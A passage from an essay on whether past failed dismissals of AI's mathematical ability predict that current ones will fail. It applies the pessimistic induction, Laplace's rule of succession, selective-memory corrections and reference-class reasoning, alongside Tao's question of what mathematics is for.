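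AI progress would still leave open what mathematics is for, which is the subject of most of Tao's essay. He asks readers to assume, whether or not they believe it, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research at a reasonable cost, and then asks what mathematicians want. He argues that "solve as many problems as possible" is an inadequate answer because the solutions must also be correct. People must then be able to understand them, the community must digest and accept them, and finally someone must work them into the standard theory that students learn. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians rarely had to say which they cared about. But AI can now produce proofs much faster than people can absorb them.

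Even inside AI companies, some people think a machine can't understand something for a person. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said we may be able to outsource thinking within a few years, but "You have to do the understanding for yourself". Collas calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. A better model could not refute either statement, and might help people understand more.

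Mathematicians disagree about these values. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that truth and beauty are there "when you're zoomed out", but that up close "you just want to win". A machine that always solves the hard problems first takes away much of the point for someone who does mathematics mainly to be first, however well it explains its solutions. But the same machine could be an excellent teacher for someone who mainly wants to understand.

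Some arguments for human understanding of mathematics depend on factual claims that could prove false. Tao says that many applications of mathematics become feasible only after people have fully digested the theory behind them. If AI systems regularly built useful technology from proofs that nobody had digested, that argument would be much weaker. But people who want to understand mathematics for its own sake would have no reason to change their minds.

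## Do past failed dismissals show that current ones will fail?

People who make the moving-goalpost argument infer that current dismissals will probably fail because past ones did, without examining the current ones. People were reasoning this way from failed claims that something would "never" happen long before computers existed.

In 1823 Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas wrote that failed attempts to isolate the colouring matter of blood made it almost certain that nobody would ever find it. Forty years later scientists had isolated and analysed it, and we call it haemoglobin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts how the physiologist Charles Richet used the case in 1895 to answer critics who called science bankrupt. He concluded only that it is unreasonable to say of any scientific question that we will never answer it. This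 is much weaker than saying we will answer them all, and in the same article Richet wrote that the inner nature of things escapes science.

### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers have studied this form of argument most closely in a debate about whether successful scientific theories are true. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists a dozen theories that were once successful although the things they described do not exist. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off) and the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. The ether theory correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. Laudan guessed that there were half a dozen theories like these for every successful past theory about real things.

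In the moving-goalpost argument, the failure of past dismissals is evidence that current ones will probably fail too. This has the same form as what philosophers call the pessimistic induction, the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past were. The moving-goalpost argument therefore faces many of the same objections.

One problem is that nobody knows how to count the cases. Laudan lists the optical and the electromagnetic ether separately, but someone else might count them as one theory. Similarly, if fifty people said that AI would not win an olympiad gold medal, a critic could count one failed dismissal or fifty.

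According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi collected 124 examples of theories and drew 40 at random, instead of hand-picking a list. Scientists had abandoned 15% of the 40 and still accepted 72%. This shows how misleading a list can be when its author went looking for failures. It doesn't show that most theories are true, because the sample is small and recent theories have had little time to fail.

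### Ten out of ten

To see how much a record of failed dismissals can prove, suppose there have been ten dismissals of AI's mathematical ability and all ten failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described a rule for such cases in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English translation of his early nineteenth-century work.

The rule assumes that we start out knowing nothing about the failure rate f, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given f, the chance of n failures in a row is fⁿ, and the chance of n + 1 in a row is fⁿ⁺¹. Averaged over all values of f, these chances are 1/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next dismissal also fails:

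(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten failures, this is 11/12, or about 92%.

That is the chance that a single dismissal will fail. People who make the moving-goalpost argument often conclude that *all* of today's dismissals will fail, which is much less certain. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next ten all fail is 11/21, or 52%.

Laplace did not think the rule was enough when we know more. For example, if the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, the rule gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise tomorrow, but he thought the odds were "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what makes it rise. He also warned that if we change the coin before each throw, we can't learn anything about the next throw from earlier ones.

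### Which dismissals people remember

The ten cases also have to be a fair sample. People are more likely to retell a dismissal that failed than a correct forecast that AI won't solve a famous problem by next summer.

Suppose that people remember every dismissal that failed but only a fifth of those that held up. If the true failure rate is 90%, then out of 100 dismissals they remember all 90 that failed and 2 of the 10 that held up, so 97.8% of the dismissals they remember failed. If the true rate is only 50%, they remember 50 that failed and 10 that held up, so 83.3% of the dismissals they remember still failed. The table shows the probability of a record of ten failures out of ten in each case.

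| True failure rate | Chance of ten out of ten if people remember everything | Chance of ten out of ten if they forget most survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 0.098% | 16.2% |
| Ratio | 357 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Ten failures would be overwhelming evidence for the higher rate if the record were complete, but they are only moderate evidence if people forget most of the dismissals that survived. If we start from Laplace's assumption that every failure rate is equally likely, the chance that the next dismissal fails is 92% with a complete record and about 79% with most survivors forgotten. If people forgot every survivor, we would see ten failures out of ten whatever the true rate, so the record would be worthless as evidence.

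The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) keeps such a record of forecasts by the opposite side, AI enthusiasts. It marks each forecast as either falsified or open, so it has no category for those that came true. It lists 18 forecasts from the years up to 2017 and marks 17 of them as falsified, including Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

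Some of the site's verdicts are also debatable. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that AI could "probably" automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The site gave this prediction a deadline of 2021, which Ng had not set, and marked it as falsified.

### Who chooses the comparison?

Applying Laplace's rule to those 17 failures gives an 18/19 chance, about 95%, that the next enthusiastic forecast will fail. The rule can give two different probabilities for the claim that AI will produce a new mathematical theory by July 2028. Treating the claim as the denial of a dismissal gives 92%, based on the invented record of ten failed dismissals. Treating it as another bold forecast about AI gives 5%, based on the website's record. Both calculations use the rule correctly, but their results differ because they use different reference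 classes, the sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate.

A good reference class contains cases that are alike in whatever affects the outcome. The website sorts its forecasts into general intelligence, superintelligence, the singularity, and jobs and society, so it is a poor guide to whether AI will prove a particular theorem. Recent forecasts about mathematics are a better guide. Theory-building fits neither class well, because it is mathematics but lacks the quick, reliable check that theorem-proving has.

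The failure rate of dismissals also depends on the mix of tasks in the reference class. Critics of the pessimistic induction, beginning with Peter Lewis, have pointed out that even a reliable test can give mostly wrong positive results when the thing it detects is rare. Skeptics could be in the same position. Suppose AI will do 980 of 1,000 tasks within ten years, and skeptics dismiss all 20 that it won't do but only 5% of those it will. They then dismiss 20 tasks correctly and 49 wrongly, so 71% of their dismissals fail even though they misjudge few tasks.

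Now suppose that AI will do only 500 of the next 1,000 tasks. The same skeptics correctly dismiss the 500 it won't do and wrongly dismiss 25 that it will, so fewer than 5% of their dismissals fail. A long list of failed dismissals can therefore mean that most of the tasks considered so far were within AI's reach. It is evidence that more dismissals will fail only if the remaining tasks are a similar mix, and there is some reason to doubt that, because no method has yet solved them.

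These numbers show only what is possible. In *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, Saatsi (2005) objects that Lewis's reasoning requires a count of all the false and unsuccessful theories, and that nobody can say which theories to include. The set of all mathematical tasks is just as hard to define. In *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Magnus and Callender (2004) use the problem of base rates to explain why "wholesale" arguments about science as a whole seem impossible to settle. That is a reason to judge dismissals of AI's mathematical ability one at a time.

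### One method, many milestones

Laplace's rule also treats the ten failures as separate pieces of evidence, but a single advance can overturn many dismissals. Larger language models mastered school word problems, and reasoning models then reached most of the other milestones. If we count methods instead of milestones, the record may contain only two successes, and the rule gives 3/4 instead of 11/12.

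This makes the evidence stronger for tasks similar to those AI has already done and weaker for tasks that differ from them. It justifies more than Laplace's 92% confidence that reasoning models will do well on next year's olympiad, but gives much less reason to expect them to invent a theory as useful as Galois's.

Saatsi retells the philosopher Marc Lange's example of a related mistake. The membership of a company's ten-person board has changed 240 times in ten years. A new director might conclude that most of the board will be gone within a year. But all 240 changes could have been in one seat, while the other nine directors stayed throughout.

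Milestones in mathematics may have changed in the same way. GSM8K, MATH and the tiers of FrontierMath replaced one another as tests of whether a machine could find an answer that somebody already knew. Saturating many such tests is little evidence about whether AI will meet a criterion such as theory-building, which was never one of them. Saatsi argues that Lange's point does not weaken Laudan's argument, because Laudan's conclusion was not about which theories scientists would replace in future. The moving-goalpost argument makes a prediction, so Lange's point does weaken it.

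### "Not by 2027" and "never"

A record that mixes dated and undated dismissals has no meaningful failure rate. Suppose that each year AI has a 20% chance of mastering a task it hasn't yet mastered. The prediction "not within a year" then fails 20% of the time, and "not within ten years" fails 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893. "Never" is certain to fail eventually. AI progresses at the same rate in all three cases, so the failure rates differ only because the predictions cover different lengths of time.

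No date can prove that AI will never do something, so every such prediction that has been settled has failed, even if most of the open ones are true. A list of famous predictions of this kind that AI has proved wrong therefore has the same defect as the website of failed forecasts.

Enthusiasts can protect themselves in the same way by saying that a dismissal "will fall one day". No model's failure can refute this, because there is always a later model. Laudan made the same complaint about philosophers who held that every branch of science eventually matures. If a science had not yet matured, they could always say that it would later.

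The skeptic's counterpart is to say "that is not real mathematics" while refusing to say what real mathematics would be. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper about how people treat AI systems' reports of their inner states, describes how such a position can develop from individually defensible reasons for caution. Together, these reasons leave no evidence that could change anyone's mind. The paper calls this an "epistemic immune system". Legitimate skeptics, by contrast, welcome the question of what would count as evidence and change their minds when they see it.

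Objections about contamination, human help and cost can be fair, but they make a skeptic's view unfalsifiable if the skeptic can't describe any mathematical result to which none of them would apply. An enthusiast's view is also unfalsifiable if the enthusiast blames every failure on a bad prompt, a faulty benchmark or an outdated model.

### What a defender can reply

A defender of the moving-goalpost argument can answer the charge of selective memory by pointing to forecasts that people wrote down in advance, since most of those about mathematics predicted slower progress than occurred.

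People have also kept moving their forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier again next year should move them now. But these revisions are changes of opinion, not results, and Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can shift such dates by 10 to 15 years.

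The written forecasts therefore suggest only that someone who says "not for decades" about a well-defined mathematical problem should probably expect a shorter wait. They are too few, and too closely tied to one burst of progress, to support a broader conclusion. They also can't show that a "never" is false, because a forecaster who was wrong about how soon AI would do one thing may still be right that it will never do another.

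Another reply, which uses Laplace's point about the sunrise, is that we know a good deal about what causes AI progress. Companies are still investing, and reinforcement learning still works wherever a computer can check the answer. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power, investment and the gains from larger training runs help predict what comes next. This reply is better than any count of failed dismissals, and it makes the count largely unnecessary, because if we know why AI will solve a certain kind of problem, it hardly matters how many skeptics were wrong about other kinds. But the reply applies only to tasks on which those causes work. To use it for theory-building, a defender would have to show that developers can find a reliable way to score new theories, or that models can learn to build theories without one.

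Finally, the defender can give up prediction and claim only that the record shifts the burden of proof. Saatsi reads Laudan's argument this way, as an attempt to show that a theory's success is not a reliable sign of its truth, not that today's theories are false. Similarly, past failures may show that a strong feeling that machines can't do something is not a reliable sign that they can't. This claim requires less evidence from the record than a prediction does, though the failures still have to be a fair sample. It works well against people whose only reason for doubt is that feeling.

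The argument from past failures works less well against a skeptic who gives reasons. Philosophers have similarly debated whether today's scientific theories should be exempt from the pessimistic induction. Ludwig Fahrbach argued that they should, because the discarded theories date from the period when the first 5% of all scientific work was done, while most theories of the last 50 to 80 years have survived. Brad Wray replied that scientists could have said the same in 1890 or 1950 and would have been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people who make the same claim at different times are not equally justified. Einstein's theory of gravity has far better evidence than the crystalline spheres had.

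A skeptic who says "this time the obstacle is real" can expect Wray's reply, and can answer it by describing the obstacle. The evidence does not have to be overwhelming. If the record, corrected for selective memory, gives a dismissal a 79% chance of failing, the odds that it fails are a little under four to one. Evidence that is four times as likely if the task is out of reach as if it is not would bring those odds to about even.
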